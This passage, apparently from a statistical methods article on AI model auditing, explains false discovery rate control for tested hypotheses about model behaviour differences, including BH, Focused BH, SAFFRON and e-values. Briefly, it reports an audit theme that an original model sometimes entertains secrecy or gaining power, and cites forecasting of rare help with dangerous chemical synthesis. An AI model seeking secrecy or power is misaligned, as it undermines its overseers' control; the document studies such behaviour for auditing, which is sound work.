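Setting the screening data aside reduces power, though. In a simulation with 20 real effects, *Admissibility and Complete Classes for False Discovery Rate Control with E-values* (2026) compared procedures based on e-values, an alternative to p-values in which large values count as evidence. A procedure that used all the data found 54% of the real effects, compared with 18% for one that withheld the screening data. The two-stage design above does better only because it takes the judgments it would have used on dropped hypotheses and uses them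 on the ones that remain.

Pooling the two sets of data is risky if the screening data are flawed. In the simulation, contaminating the screening data raised the pooled procedure's false discovery rate to about 7%, above its limit. In an audit, a cheap screening judge that favors one model's style could raise the rate in the same way. Pooling also requires the auditor to correct for all 200 hypotheses, not only the survivors, because the screening results helped to choose which ones survived.

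### Removing duplicates and weighting hypotheses

If two hypotheses are nearly the same, testing both wastes half of the samples. Suppose the batch of 200 is 100 distinct hypotheses, each written twice, and 10 of the 100 describe real behaviors. If the auditor tests every version on its own 144 judgments, BH at 10% finds at least one version of about 7 of the 10 behaviors. Testing only one version of each hypothesis, on 288 judgments, raises that to about 9.

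To keep the p-values valid, the auditor has to choose between versions of a hypothesis based on their wording or on the data the proposer saw. Keeping whichever version has the smaller p-value gives a false hypothesis two chances to pass, and the correction counts only one.

Weights let an auditor favor the hypotheses most likely to be true without dropping the rest. *False discovery rate control with compound p-values* (2025) describes the method, which Genovese and colleagues introduced in 2006. The auditor gives each hypothesis a weight, divides its p-value by that weight, and runs BH on the results. The weights must add up to the number of hypotheses, so raising one means lowering others. If the auditor fixes the weights in advance, BH still keeps the false discovery rate within its limit when the tests are independent or have a common form of positive dependence.

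Suppose the auditor gives 50 of the 200 hypotheses a weight of 3 and the other 150 a weight of 1/3. If the favored 50 include 15 of the 20 real behaviors, BH at 10% finds 11.7 real behaviors on average instead of 9.4. If the auditor's guesses are no better than chance, the favored 50 include only 5, and BH finds 7.6. Bad weights reduce power, but the false discovery rate guarantee still holds.

The weights could come from earlier audits or from the proposer's own estimate of how likely each hypothesis is. They can also depend on screening data, as long as those data are independent of the final p-values and the weights satisfy a limit on their average size. In the simulation with 20 real effects, learning weights from the screening data raised the share of effects found from 18% to 47%, which recovered about 82% of the loss from withholding those data. Contaminated screening data made the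 learned weights less useful, but the weighted procedure still found more effects than the unweighted one.

### Behaviors too rare to sample

All these methods need the behavior to appear in the sample. If it occurs in one answer out of 1,000, the chance of missing it in *n* independent answers is 0.999ⁿ, so reducing that chance to 5% takes 2,995 answers. With 400 answers, the chance of seeing the behavior at least once is 33%. With 60 judged answers from each model per hypothesis, as in the distillation audit, it would be 6%. Pope and colleagues acknowledge that their pipeline evaluates typical answers and may miss rare failures.

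Proving a difference takes many more answers. Suppose B shows the behavior once in 1,000 answers and A never does. As with the earlier coin tosses, Bonferroni's threshold for 200 hypotheses requires at least 12 cases, all from B. An 80% chance of seeing that many takes about 15,000 answers from each model. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of ordinary answers would produce about 150 false flags per model, against about 15 real cases from B, so people would have to read the flagged answers.

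Better prompts help more than a larger sample. A behavior that occurs in one of every 1,000 answers overall may occur in one of every ten on 1% of topics. An auditor who guesses the right topic needs 29 answers for a 95% chance of seeing the behavior at least once, which is enough to show that the model can produce it.

Forecasting is another option. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) studied each query's elicitation probability, the chance that it produces a given behavior. They found that the largest of these probabilities grow predictably with the number of queries, which let them forecast behaviors such as help with dangerous chemical synthesis across up to a thousand times more queries than they had tested.

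### Missed behaviors and false alarms

In a safety audit, a missed behavior may reach millions of users, while a false alarm may only require another test. This favors a loose limit. In the batch of 200, raising *q* from 5% to 10% adds 2.8 real findings and 0.6 false ones. Going from 10% to 20% adds 3.1 real and 1.8 false. Dropping the correction adds another 3.5 real and 6.3 false, or slightly less than two false alarms per real behavior. If missing a behavior is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the auditor should not correct at all.

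That conclusion depends on 10% of the hypotheses being real. If only 2 of the 200 are, uncorrected testing produces about six false alarms for each real finding. If none are, every finding is a false alarm. The auditor doesn't know how many are real, so BH has an advantage because its cut-off gets stricter when few hypotheses pass.

False alarms also create work beyond a retest. Somebody has to read the transcripts, work out what the finding means and decide what to do about it, and an investigator who has followed up several false findings may skim the next one. Madras and colleagues point to evidence that people distrust systems they see as unreliable. They argue that false discovery rates of 40% or more make an auditing system "practically unusable" where reliability matters most. But their remedy, a version of BH for e-values, reduced the number of true discoveries by 36% on average.

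The two sides are mostly talking about different lists. A loose limit makes sense for the list that software retests on fresh outputs, because a hundred judgments cost a fraction of a cent and most of the false alarms will disappear before anyone reads them. The list that goes to investigators should have a stricter limit, such as 10%, and include adjusted p-values so that a team with time for only five findings can start with the strongest.

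### A benchmark with planted effects

Any choice of *q* assumes that the procedure keeps the false discovery rate at or below *q*. *LLM GerryMandering* (Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues, 2026) tested several corrections on data with known answers. The paper studies whether language models treat people with a combination of identities, such as queer and transgender, differently from what the two identities would predict separately. Models rated 10,000 invented people on 82 questionnaire items, and the researchers tested 738 pairs of identity values, or "cells".

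For the benchmark, they rebuilt the answers of three models so that each identity kept its own effect but no pair had any extra effect. In some datasets they then planted extra effects of known size in chosen cells. One method they tested fits a separate regression to each item, or to each of nine scores that combine related items. These are its results with ordinary ("classical") standard errors:

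| Data | Correction | Planted cells found | Flagged cells that were planted | Datasets with a false flag when nothing was planted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine scores | Bonferroni | 78% | 93% | 36% |
| Nine scores | BH | 89% | 64% | 38% |
| Single items | Bonferroni | 99% | 15% | 100% |
| Single items | BH | 99.7% | 5% | 100% |
| Single items, rounded | Bonferroni | 86% | 20% | 100% |
| Single items, rounded | BH | 96% | 7% | 100% |

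BH found more planted cells than Bonferroni's correction, but many more of its flags were false. BH allows more false findings by design, so some drop in precision is normal. But in the batch of 200, precision falls only from 99% with Bonferroni to 91% with BH at 10%, while here it falls from 93% to at most 64%.

The last column shows that the p-values were invalid. With valid p-values, Bonferroni's correction would produce a false flag in at most 5% of datasets when nothing is planted, but here it produced one in 36% to 100%. Classical standard errors assume that the answers are equally noisy in every cell. When Rahul and colleagues switched to HC3 standard errors, which allow the noise to differ, the rate fell to 9.3% for the nine scores and 3.3% for single items. Invalid p-values therefore explain most of the false flags in those datasets.

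They don't explain the rounded data, where 99% of datasets still had a false flag after the switch. Questionnaire answers are whole numbers, and rounding can create a real combined effect. Suppose a persona's underlying score is 2.2, each of two identities adds 0.2, and scores above 2.5 round to 3. Either identity alone leaves the answer at 2, but together they raise it to 3. The null hypothesis is then false on the answer scale, even though nobody planted a combined effect.

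A strong effect in one cell also distorts the estimates for other cells that share one of its identities, so cells with no planted effect can be flagged. With HC3 errors and effects planted in single items, only 53% of the cells flagged after Bonferroni's correction were planted ones. Rahul and colleagues saw this distortion in real answers too. Once they accounted for the queer transgender cell, the cell for queer men stayed significant in only 4 of the 12 models where it had been flagged.

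BH probably has another problem here, because its limit applies to individual tests while the benchmark counts cells. Suppose 10 planted cells each pass on 8 of the 9 scores. With those 80 true discoveries, a 5% limit allows 4 false ones. If the 4 fall in different unplanted cells, 4 of the 14 flagged cells are false, or 29%, even with valid p-values. An auditor who tests each behavior on several groups of prompts and then counts behaviors would have the same problem. Rahul and colleagues never ran BH with HC3 errors, so they can't separate this effect from that of the invalid p-values.

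Running one test per cell on all nine scores together avoids the mismatch. The researchers' method does this while controlling the family-wise error rate. It found 84% of the planted cells with 99% precision, but that comparison favors it because the researchers planted effects in cells that the method had already flagged in real answers. When they put the whole effect into a single item, their method found 53% of the planted cells, while the item-by-item regression with HC3 errors and Bonferroni correction found 97%.

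## Overlapping and reworded hypotheses

The proof that BH limits the false discovery rate assumes independent tests, but tests in an audit often overlap. A proposer may write that model B "hedges more", "expresses more doubt" and "avoids firm recommendations", and the auditor may test all three on the same answers. If B's answers in that sample happen to be slightly more cautious than usual, all three p-values fall.

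Tests of reworded hypotheses are correlated because they share answers, not because the wording is similar. If an auditor tests two versions of a false claim on separate prompts, chance variation in one sample doesn't affect the other. Pope and colleagues test each hypothesis on answers to its own group of prompts, so their p-values should be close to independent, even though many of their hypotheses describe the same differences. Arcuschin and colleagues test every concept on the same pool of applications, so their tests are probably correlated. Their guarantee still holds because Bonferroni's correction works under any dependence.

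### When BH tolerates overlap

In *The Control of the False Discovery Rate in Multiple Testing under Dependency*, Benjamini and Yekutieli (2001) proved that BH still keeps the false discovery rate within its limit under a condition called positive regression dependence, or PRDS. The condition requires that, for any hypothesis whose null is true, stronger evidence for that hypothesis never makes strong evidence for the others less likely. One-sided tests with roughly normal statistics meet the condition if no true null's statistic is negatively correlated with any other statistic in the family.

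A false finding makes up a larger share of a short list of findings than of a long one. Under positive dependence, the luck that gives a false hypothesis a small p-value tends to lower the other p-values too, which lengthens the list and reduces the false finding's share.

Negative correlations can break this. Suppose B asks more follow-up questions than A but doesn't write longer explanations, and the proposer writes 20 hypotheses that falsely claim it does. Answers that contain a question tend to be shorter, so a sample with unusually few questions from B will tend to have longer explanations from B. That weakens the evidence for the real difference and strengthens the evidence for all 20 false ones, so the false hypotheses tend to be accepted in the same samples where the real one is missed. *How Much Can Gaussian Dependence Inflate the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure's FDR?* (2026) uses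 a similar arrangement for one-sided tests, in which the true nulls are positively correlated with each other but not with the real effects.

Tests of opposite claims, such as "B hedges more" and "B hedges less", are negatively correlated when the auditor runs them on the same answers. Benjamini and Yekutieli note that the error rate exceeds its limit only very slightly at the usual levels for two negatively correlated normal tests when both nulls are true.

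BH can fail to control the false discovery rate (FDR) when normal tests are correlated and two-sided, meaning they count a large difference in either direction. *The Benjamini–Hochberg Procedure Can Fail to Control the FDR* (July 2026) proved this with a counterexample. The question had been open for years, and many statisticians, including Benjamini, had believed BH was safe for these tests with any correlations. The counterexample was built specifically to make BH fail, so it doesn't show how far the FDR would exceed its target in a typical audit. An auditor can usually avoid two-sided tests because most proposed hypotheses already state a direction.

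### The Benjamini-Yekutieli correction

Benjamini and Yekutieli also gave a version of BH that works however the tests depend on each other. The auditor divides *q* by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*m* and then runs BH as usual. For 200 hypotheses the sum is 5.88, so for a 10% limit the auditor runs BH at 1.7%.

| Rank of p-value | BH line, 10% | Benjamini-Yekutieli line, 10% | Bonferroni threshold, 5% |
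|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0005 | 0.000085 | 0.00025 |
| 3 | 0.0015 | 0.000255 | 0.00025 |
| 10 | 0.0050 | 0.00085 | 0.00025 |
| 40 | 0.0200 | 0.0034 | 0.00025 |

With only one or two findings, the Benjamini-Yekutieli correction is stricter than Bonferroni's. In the earlier batch with 20 real behaviors, it would find about 3.4 on average, compared with 9.4 for BH and 3.2 for Bonferroni's correction. An auditor with so few findings might as well use Bonferroni's correction or Holm's rule, which also remain valid under any dependence between tests and give a stronger guarantee. The Benjamini-Yekutieli correction is more useful when many hypotheses pass. If 100 of the 135 Persona hypotheses passed in the distillation audit, the correction's cut-off at 5% would be 0.0068, about 18 times Bonferroni's.

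Dividing by 5.88 protects against the worst possible dependence, which Benjamini and Yekutieli call "quite bizarre, and rarely encountered in practice". Plain BH is a reasonable choice when the overlap comes mostly from rewordings of the same claims in the same direction. The next section covers a version of BH for e-values that allows any dependence.

### The same average, very different audits

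Overlap makes the false discovery proportion vary much more from one audit to the next, even when BH keeps the false discovery rate within its limit. Suppose again that 20 of 200 hypotheses are real, but now the evidence for them is so strong that they always pass BH at 10%. The 180 false hypotheses may all be separate claims, or some may be rewordings that get identical p-values because the auditor tests them on the same answers.

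| The 180 false hypotheses | Audits with no false findings | Audits with over 30% false findings | False discovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 separate claims | 15% | under 1% | 9% |
| 10 claims, 18 wordings each | 82% | 18% | 9% |
| 1 claim, 180 wordings | 90% | 10% | 9% |

Most audits contain a few false findings when the claims are separate, but none when each claim has 18 wordings. With 18 wordings, though, a single false claim that passes by chance adds 18 false findings to the 20 real ones. In the last row, the false claim gets a p-value of 0.1 or less in one audit out of ten, and all 180 of its wordings then pass together, which makes 90% of the list false.

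This matters most to someone who relies on a single audit. Checking the whole cluster takes little work, though, because the same chance variation in the answers affects all the wordings, so only one of them needs to be retested on fresh answers.

### Forty-four findings, five behaviors

Rewording also changes what the false discovery rate measures. Suppose 44 of 200 hypotheses pass, of which 40 describe the same real behavior and 4 are unrelated false claims. The false discovery proportion is 4/44, or 9%, which is below the 10% target for BH. But if a reader merges the duplicates, four of the five remaining claims are false, or 80%.

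This outcome is typical for such a batch. The 40 real versions raise the cut-off to about 0.022, and at that level 160 unrelated false hypotheses produce about 3.5 false findings on average. BH still limits the false discovery rate among hypotheses, but readers usually care about the rate among behaviors. Geneticists have the same problem when they test many traits against many genetic variants and then report a list of variants. *Many phenotypes without many false discoveries* shows that limiting the false discovery rate over all the tests does not limit it for the variants.

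The hiring results from Arcuschin and colleagues show how much duplicates can inflate a count. Across the seven models, the six versions of gender bias produced 11 findings, six versions of racial bias produced another 11, and there was one finding about Spanish speakers, for a total of 23. Counting each kind of bias once per model reduces the total to 11. The researchers reported every version because different versions may capture slightly different aspects of a bias. That is a sensible reason to publish them all, but the number of findings is then a poor measure of how many biases the pipeline found.

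Merging overlapping findings doesn't invalidate a limit on the family-wise error rate, because that limit also holds for any subset of the findings. The Benjamini-Hochberg (BH) procedure limits the false discovery rate only for the full list, so the rate can exceed the limit after merging.

### Choosing from the list after BH

An auditor with 44 findings will want to shorten the list. Picking the most interesting ones is risky because surprising findings are more likely to be false than obvious ones. Keeping one finding per cluster removes mostly real findings if real behaviors have more reworded versions than false ones, even though this method seems more neutral.

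Katsevich, Sabatti and Bogomolov (2018), in *Filtering the rejection set while preserving false discovery rate control*, measured this in simulated genetic data. They created 3,000 variants in 100 blocks of 30 strongly correlated variants. Ten blocks contained a variant that affected the simulated trait. They ran BH at 10% and then kept the variant with the smallest p-value in each block, as geneticists commonly do. In one example run, 8% of the findings were false before this filtering and 36% afterward. The filtered list contained variants from 9 of the 10 blocks with a real effect and from 5 blocks without one. Averaged over 500 runs, the false discovery rate after filtering was also far above 10%.

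Pope and colleagues do something similar to make their results easier to read. A judge scores a shared set of answers under every validated hypothesis, and software groups hypotheses whose scores rise and fall together into three to eight clusters, but never more than a third of the number of hypotheses. From each cluster, it keeps the hypothesis with the highest AUC among the half that correlate best with the rest of the cluster.

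The 5% limit doesn't apply to these representatives. This probably matters little for the distilled model, because nearly all of its roughly 146 findings seem to be real. The unlearned model had only about 11 findings, enough for three clusters. If one of those findings is false and forms its own cluster, a third of the representatives are false. Choosing representatives by highest AUC favors real differences, but it also makes the representatives look stronger than they are.

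Their pipeline also gives the validated hypotheses to GPT-5, which summarizes recurring themes and cites the hypotheses behind each one. One theme is that the distilled model promotes human supervision, while the original sometimes entertains secrecy or gaining power. Pope and colleagues call this step "purely descriptive" and leave statistical validation of the themes to future work.

That caution is justified, because a theme is a new statement that no test has checked. A hypothesis that bundles several differences can pass because of only one of them. If ten validated hypotheses each mention both step-by-step reasoning and support for human oversight, all ten could have passed because of the reasoning alone. A theme about oversight that cites all ten would then look well supported even if the models don't differ on oversight. A reader can use the citations to trace the theme to its hypotheses,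 but not to the part of each hypothesis that the data supported.

### Merging before the test

Merging duplicates before testing saves samples, as the previous section showed, and keeps duplicates from inflating the number of findings. In the example with 44 findings, merging the 40 versions of the real behavior leaves 161 hypotheses. If the evidence for that behavior is strong, it is then the only finding from BH at 10% in about 82% of audits.

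Grouping hypotheses by wording keeps the grouping independent of the test results, but it can miss duplicates that share few words. Grouping them by the judge's scores, as Pope and colleagues do, may catch more. An auditor could do this before testing by having the judge score only the answers the proposer was given. Scoring the held-out answers for this purpose would be riskier, even with the model names hidden. A hypothesis whose scores closely track those of a real difference will also tend to separate the models, so the groups would reveal something about the test results.

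Another option is to keep the proposer from writing duplicates. Pope and colleagues' pipeline has an optional setting that summarizes the themes of earlier hypotheses and prompts the proposer to look for something else. The pipeline updates this summary after every ten hypotheses that pass a provisional test. Test results therefore influence what the proposer writes next, so this setting needs the sequential methods in the next section.

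### Testing groups, then members

An auditor who wants to keep several versions of a hypothesis can first test them as a group. Suppose three hypotheses about hedging have p-values of 0.004, 0.03 and 0.20. The Simes test multiplies each p-value by the size of the group, divides it by its rank from smallest to largest, and takes the smallest result as the group's p-value. The results here are 0.012, 0.045 and 0.20, so the group's p-value is 0.012. A small value is evidence that at least one of the three hypotheses is true, but doesn't identify which. The auditor then runs BH on the group p-values, so the false discovery rate applies to groups. Katsevich and colleagues' results imply that this procedure is valid under positive dependence.

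Finding out which versions are real requires a second step. *Hierarchical False Discovery Rate–Controlling Methodology* (Yekutieli, 2008) runs BH on the groups, then again within each group that passed. If each step is run at level *q*, the false discovery rate for the most specific findings is at most 2 × (number of levels) × *q*, times a constant that is usually near 1 and never above 1.44. With two levels, an auditor who wants a 10% limit should run each step at about 2.5%.

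The proof requires independent p-values throughout, which *Hypotheses on a tree* (2021) calls a very strong assumption. Rewordings tested on the same answers clearly violate it. The method still stayed within its limit in Katsevich and colleagues' simulations with correlated tests, but that is weaker assurance than a proof. Lynch and Guo (2016) developed alternatives for hierarchies that make more discoveries in some situations. *Hypotheses on a tree* points out that controlling the rate over all discoveries together, as such methods do, gives little assurance about the rate at each level.

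Abeliuk, Alarcón and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Third-Person Audits*, recommend Yekutieli's approach for language model audits. They asked three models for advice under Chilean names that signal gender and social class, and applied BH only across the words within each comparison. They did not correct across their nine topics, three models and many measures, so they treat patterns across topics as descriptive. A hierarchy would suit that structure, but many of their measures come from the same responses, so the independence condition would probably fail.

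### Correcting for the filter

If an auditor wants to filter after testing, Katsevich and colleagues' Focused BH accounts for that step. For each possible cut-off *t*, it estimates the share of false findings among those that remain after filtering:

estimated share = *m* × *t* / (number of findings left after the filter).

Focused BH then uses the largest cut-off that keeps this estimate at or below *q*. In the example, BH's cut-off of 0.022 gives an estimate of 200 × 0.022/44, or 10%, before merging. Merging leaves five findings, which raises the estimate to 88%, close to the actual 80%. Focused BH would therefore lower the cut-off. With one behavior left, the cut-off is 0.0005, and the 160 unrelated hypotheses then produce a false finding in about 8% of audits.

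The auditor has to choose the filter before seeing the results. Under positive dependence, the filter must also be monotonic, meaning that lowering p-values and adding findings to the initial list never reduces the number of findings left after filtering. Keeping the best hypothesis in each predefined cluster qualifies, because an extra finding can add a cluster but never remove one. Pope and colleagues' consolidation may not qualify, because it redraws the clusters for each list, so one extra finding could reduce eight clusters to five.

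If the tests are independent, the filter can be almost any fixed rule that depends only on which hypotheses passed, not on their p-values. In principle, it could even be a language model with a fixed prompt and repeatable output that picks the most interesting findings, though the auditor would have to run it at every possible cut-off, up to 200 times. Katsevich and colleagues also offer a version with the Benjamini-Yekutieli correction that allows any filter and any dependence between tests, but they warn that it may be very conservative.

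How many real findings a method misses depends on the data. In the simulated run described above, Focused BH reported 6 of the 10 real blocks and no false ones. Katsevich and colleagues also tested one genetic variant against 3,265 disease codes in British health records and kept only the most specific findings. BH reported 28, Focused BH 24, Holm's rule 13 and Yekutieli's method 1. Yekutieli's method did better in simulations where the real effects were concentrated in one branch of the hierarchy.

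Focused BH's guarantee doesn't hold when a person reads the list and picks favorites, because the selection rule wasn't fixed in advance. An auditor who expects this should limit the family-wise error rate. The guarantee also doesn't extend to newly written themes, because a filter can only select hypotheses already on the list. The auditor can instead treat each theme as a new hypothesis and test it on fresh answers. Pope and colleagues' article lists nine themes for its three modified models. With Bonferroni's correction for nine tests, an 80% chance of detecting an AUC of 0.62 takes about 265 judgments per theme. Those 265 judgments would cost about two cents at the article's prices, plus the cost of generating the answers.

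## Testing hypotheses that arrive one after another

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure (BH) needs the full list of p-values before it can report anything, because its cut-off depends on how many hypotheses pass. An auditing agent doesn't have that list, because it proposes a hypothesis, queries the target model and looks at the result before proposing another. If model B seems to hedge more on questions about drug doses, the agent may try vaccines next, or collect another 50 answers if the first result was borderline.

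This way of working creates three separate problems. Nobody knows the number of tests in advance, so the auditor can't divide an error rate by it. Later hypotheses depend on earlier results. And the agent may keep sampling until a test passes, which makes that test's p-value invalid.

The auditor can solve the first problem crudely by giving test number *j* a share *w*ⱼ of the 5% error rate, with shares that add up to 1. For example, *w*ⱼ = 1/(*j*(*j* + 1)) gives shares of 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on. By the union bound, the chance of any false finding is still at most 5%, however many tests the agent runs. But the 200th test gets a threshold of 0.0000012, about 200 times stricter than the Bonferroni threshold for 200 planned tests.

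### Sampling until a test passes

The earlier hedging example shows how much repeated testing can raise the false positive rate. If the null hypothesis is true, each question on which only one of the two models hedges is a fair coin toss, with either model equally likely to be the one that hedges. Suppose the agent runs the exact one-sided test after every such disagreement and stops as soon as the p-value is 0.05 or less.

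The agent can first stop after five disagreements, if B alone hedged in all five, which has a probability of 1/32, or 3.1%. It can next stop after eight, if B alone hedged in seven. Eight sequences have exactly one exception, but in three of them the exception comes after the fifth disagreement, when the agent has already stopped. The other five sequences add 5/256, or 2.0%, which already brings the total above 5%.

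| Disagreements | B alone hedges on | Chance of a false finding by then |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 3.1% |
| 8 | 7 | 5.1% |
| 11 | 9 | 6.3% |
| 13 | 10 | 7.9% |
| 16 | 12 | 8.8% |
| 18 | 13 | 9.9% |

A single test after 18 disagreements would have a false positive rate of 4.8%, so testing every time doubles it. The rate keeps rising with more data. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that an auditor who checks the p-value continuously will eventually reject a true null hypothesis with probability one. Alpha spending, described earlier, prevents this when the auditor has planned the total amount of data, but an agent that decides how much to collect as it goes has no planned total.

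### Fresh queries and reused data

Testing each hypothesis on new answers to new prompts largely solves the second problem, because the p-value is then valid no matter how the agent arrived at the hypothesis. A target model can produce new answers on demand, whereas an analyst of airline reviews has a fixed collection and soon runs out of held-out data.

This relies on what Madras and colleagues call memoryless sampling, which means that, given the prompt, the model's output doesn't depend on anything earlier in the audit. They note that any static model meets this condition. A model that remembers previous sessions would violate it, as would an interface that returns stored answers to repeated prompts. Fresh queries also don't address the other two problems.

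Sometimes the auditor has to reuse data, for instance when the developer has withdrawn the model or the labels come from people. Dwork and colleagues proposed a reusable holdout for this, which *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) implements as an algorithm called Thresholdout. The analyst asks for an average, such as the share of answers that hedge. Thresholdout computes it on both the training and holdout data and compares the two results, with random noise added. If they roughly agree, it returns the training figure, which reveals almost nothing new about the holdout data. If they disagree, it returns the holdout figure with noise and deducts one from a fixed budget. It stops answering when the budget runs out.

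The guarantee comes from differential privacy, which limits how much any single record can affect the results. The privacy parameter is 2*B*/(σ*n*), where *B* is the budget, σ the scale of the noise and *n* the number of holdout records. With 400 held-out answers, a budget of 10 and a parameter of 0.5, the noise has a scale of 0.1. That is as large as the gap between hedging on 30% and on 40% of questions, so the method suits much larger datasets than most audits have. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) adds that the number of bad hypotheses the method can handle grows only with the square of the holdout size. When the target model is still available, new queries are better.

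### An error budget that discoveries refill

Procedures for online control of the false discovery rate (FDR) decide on each hypothesis before the next one arrives. Foster and Stine proposed the first, alpha-investing, in 2008. *PAPRIKA* (2020), which develops a privacy-preserving method of this kind, describes the general scheme as a starting budget that each test reduces and each discovery adds to.

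In alpha-investing, an auditor with a 10% limit starts with 0.10 of "alpha-wealth". A test at threshold *a* reduces this wealth by *a*/(1 − *a*) if it fails and adds 0.10 if it passes. Two failures at a threshold of 0.02 reduce the wealth to 0.059, and a discovery on the third test raises it to 0.159. The auditor can then use looser thresholds, whereas an auditor who finds nothing has to tighten them.

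The reason for the reward is clearer in a related method, LORD. A false hypothesis tested at threshold *a* passes with probability at most *a*, so the expected number of false discoveries so far is at most the sum of the thresholds used. LORD keeps that sum, divided by the number of discoveries, at or below the limit. Each discovery increases the divisor, which allows the sum to grow.

LORD's weakness is that it counts every test's significance level toward its estimate of false discoveries, including tests of real behaviors, which can't produce false discoveries. *SAFFRON* (Ramdas, Zrnic and colleagues, 2018) addresses this with the same idea as Storey's estimate for BH, that large p-values come mainly from true nulls. It counts double the significance level for tests with p-values above 0.5 and nothing for the rest.

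### SAFFRON on six hypotheses

Suppose the auditor sets a 10% limit, starts with 0.05 of wealth and uses the shares 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on from above. The starting wealth is the first pot. The first discovery adds a second pot of 0.05, and every later discovery adds a pot of 0.10. Before each test, the auditor multiplies each pot's size by its current share and adds the results. The threshold is half of that sum or 0.5, whichever is smaller. Each pot starts with the share 1/2 and moves to the next share only after a p-value above 0.5.

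| Test | p-value | Calculation | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | ½ × 0.05/2 | 0.0125 | – |
| 2 | 0.03 | ½ × 0.05/6 | 0.0042 | – |
| 3 | 0.001 | ½ × 0.05/6 | 0.0042 | Report |
| 4 | 0.012 | ½ × (0.05/6 + 0.05/2) | 0.0167 | Report |
| 5 | 0.85 | ½ × (0.05/6 + 0.05/2 + 0.10/2) | 0.0417 | – |
| 6 | 0.03 | ½ × (0.05/12 + 0.05/6 + 0.10/6) | 0.0146 | – |

The second test fails but uses none of the error budget, because its p-value is below 0.5. The fourth test passes only because the discovery in the third raised its threshold. SAFFRON's running estimate of the share of discoveries that are false is twice the sum of the thresholds for tests 1 and 5, divided by the two discoveries, or 5.4%.

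Given all six p-values at once, BH at 10% would report four hypotheses, including both with p-values of 0.03. SAFFRON tested the first of those before it had made any discoveries, and it can't revise that result later. If the same p-values had arrived from smallest to largest, SAFFRON would have reported all four too, so an agent should test its most promising ideas first. A long run of failures makes later thresholds much stricter. After 200 false hypotheses, half of them with p-values above 0.5, the next threshold with these shares would be 0.0000024. If the shares shrank more slowly, the threshold would fall less, but the early tests would get smaller shares.

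In simulations with 1,000 tests, Ramdas and colleagues found that SAFFRON's advantage over LORD and alpha-investing was largest when many of the hypotheses were real. SAFFRON's FDR guarantee requires the p-value of each true null to be independent of all other p-values. An agent that uses earlier results to choose hypotheses generally violates this condition, even if it tests each one on fresh queries. SAFFRON then controls only a modified FDR, the expected number of false discoveries divided by the expected number of discoveries. The two rates can be close, as they were in the uncorrected batch of 200 hypotheses. SAFFRON also assumes that each p-value comes from a valid test, so it doesn't protect against an agent that keeps sampling until a test passes.

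### A running list that steers the proposer

Pope and colleagues use SAFFRON for the optional setting, described earlier, that discourages repeated hypotheses. BH doesn't determine which hypotheses pass until all of them have been tested, so they use SAFFRON to keep a provisional list of those that have passed so far. The updates start after the first ten hypotheses. Software groups the earlier hypotheses by meaning into at most five clusters, and a language model summarizes the most central hypothesis in each.

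An error on this list does little harm, because it only steers the proposer away from a theme, and the published findings still have to pass BH. Pope and colleagues' token counts include these summaries for the distilled and edited models, so the setting was evidently on in their main experiments. Each hypothesis has its own held-out answers, which keeps its p-value valid. But BH's proof also assumes the other p-values are independent of it, and a false hypothesis that passes by luck can now change what the proposer writes next. BH's guarantee is therefore no longer exact, though the effect is probably small.

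### E-values as bets

An e-value solves the third problem by measuring evidence in a form that lets the auditor stop at any time. It is a non-negative number whose expected value is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. It can be thought of as the money the auditor has after starting with $1 and betting against the null hypothesis at fair odds. If the null is true, no betting strategy makes money on average, so a large final sum is evidence that the null is false.

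In the hedging example, B alone hedged on nine of ten disagreements. If the auditor starts with $1 and bets half of the current sum on B each time, a win multiplies the sum by 1.5 and a loss multiplies it by 0.5. Nine wins and one loss turn the $1 into 1.5⁹ × 0.5 = $19.22, so the e-value is 19.22.

Statisticians call the running product an *e-process*. If the null is true, the chance that it *ever* reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, by Ville's inequality. An agent that rejects the null only when the product reaches 20 can therefore check after every answer, and stop or continue whenever it likes, while keeping the false positive rate at or below 5%. This test is stricter than repeatedly checking p-values, which would let an agent stop after five straight wins, while this bettor needs eight. The bettor's $19.20 also falls just short of the $20 threshold, although the ordinary p-value for the same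 data was 0.011.

An auditor who already has p-values can convert them with

*E* = *k* × *p*^(*k* − 1),

for any *k* between 0 and 1 chosen in advance. With *k* = 0.5, this is 0.5/√*p*, so a p-value of 0.01 becomes 5 and one of 0.0001 becomes 50, while a p-value of 1 halves the auditor's money. The average of *E* over p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1 is exactly 1, as the definition requires. The agent can test a hypothesis on one batch of fresh answers, convert the p-value, and multiply the result by the e-value from the next batch.

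### The e-BH procedure

Wang and Ramdas (2020) adapted BH to e-values in *False discovery rate control with e-values*. In their e-BH procedure, the auditor sorts the *m* e-values from largest to smallest, finds the largest *i* for which the *i*-th e-value is at least *m*/(*iq*), and reports the top *i* hypotheses. This is the same as running BH on 1/*E*, but the guarantee is stronger because it holds however the e-values depend on each other.

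The proof uses the fact that if the list has *r* members, each has an e-value *E* of at least *m*/(*rq*). Each false finding adds 1/*r* to the false discovery proportion, and 1/*r* is at most *qE*/*m*. The proportion is therefore at most *q*/*m* times the sum of the e-values of the true nulls. Each of these e-values has an expected value of at most 1, and expected values add even when the e-values are dependent. If *m*₀ nulls are true, the FDR is therefore at most *qm*₀/*m*.

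The same argument covers any list whose members all have e-values of at least *m*/(*rq*), however the auditor picked them. With 200 hypotheses and a 10% limit, the auditor can choose any five by hand, provided each has an e-value of at least 400. Focused BH, by contrast, requires a filter fixed in advance. If flaws in the tests raise the expected e-values of true nulls from 1 to 1.2, the limit rises only from 10% to 12%.

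### What e-BH costs and what better bets recover

To make a single discovery among 200 hypotheses at a 10% limit, e-BH needs an e-value of 200/0.10 = 2,000. With *k* = 0.5, this requires 0.5/√*p* ≥ 2,000, or a p-value of about 6 in 100 million, while BH needs a p-value of only 0.0005. The threshold rises from 3.29 standard errors with BH to 5.29 with e-BH, and an 80% chance of meeting it takes about 2.2 times as many samples.

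Much of this loss comes from the choice of *k*. With *k* = 0.1, the same discovery needs a p-value of at most 0.000017, a threshold about 270 times less strict. A smaller *k* gives stronger evidence when the p-value is tiny but weaker evidence when it isn't.

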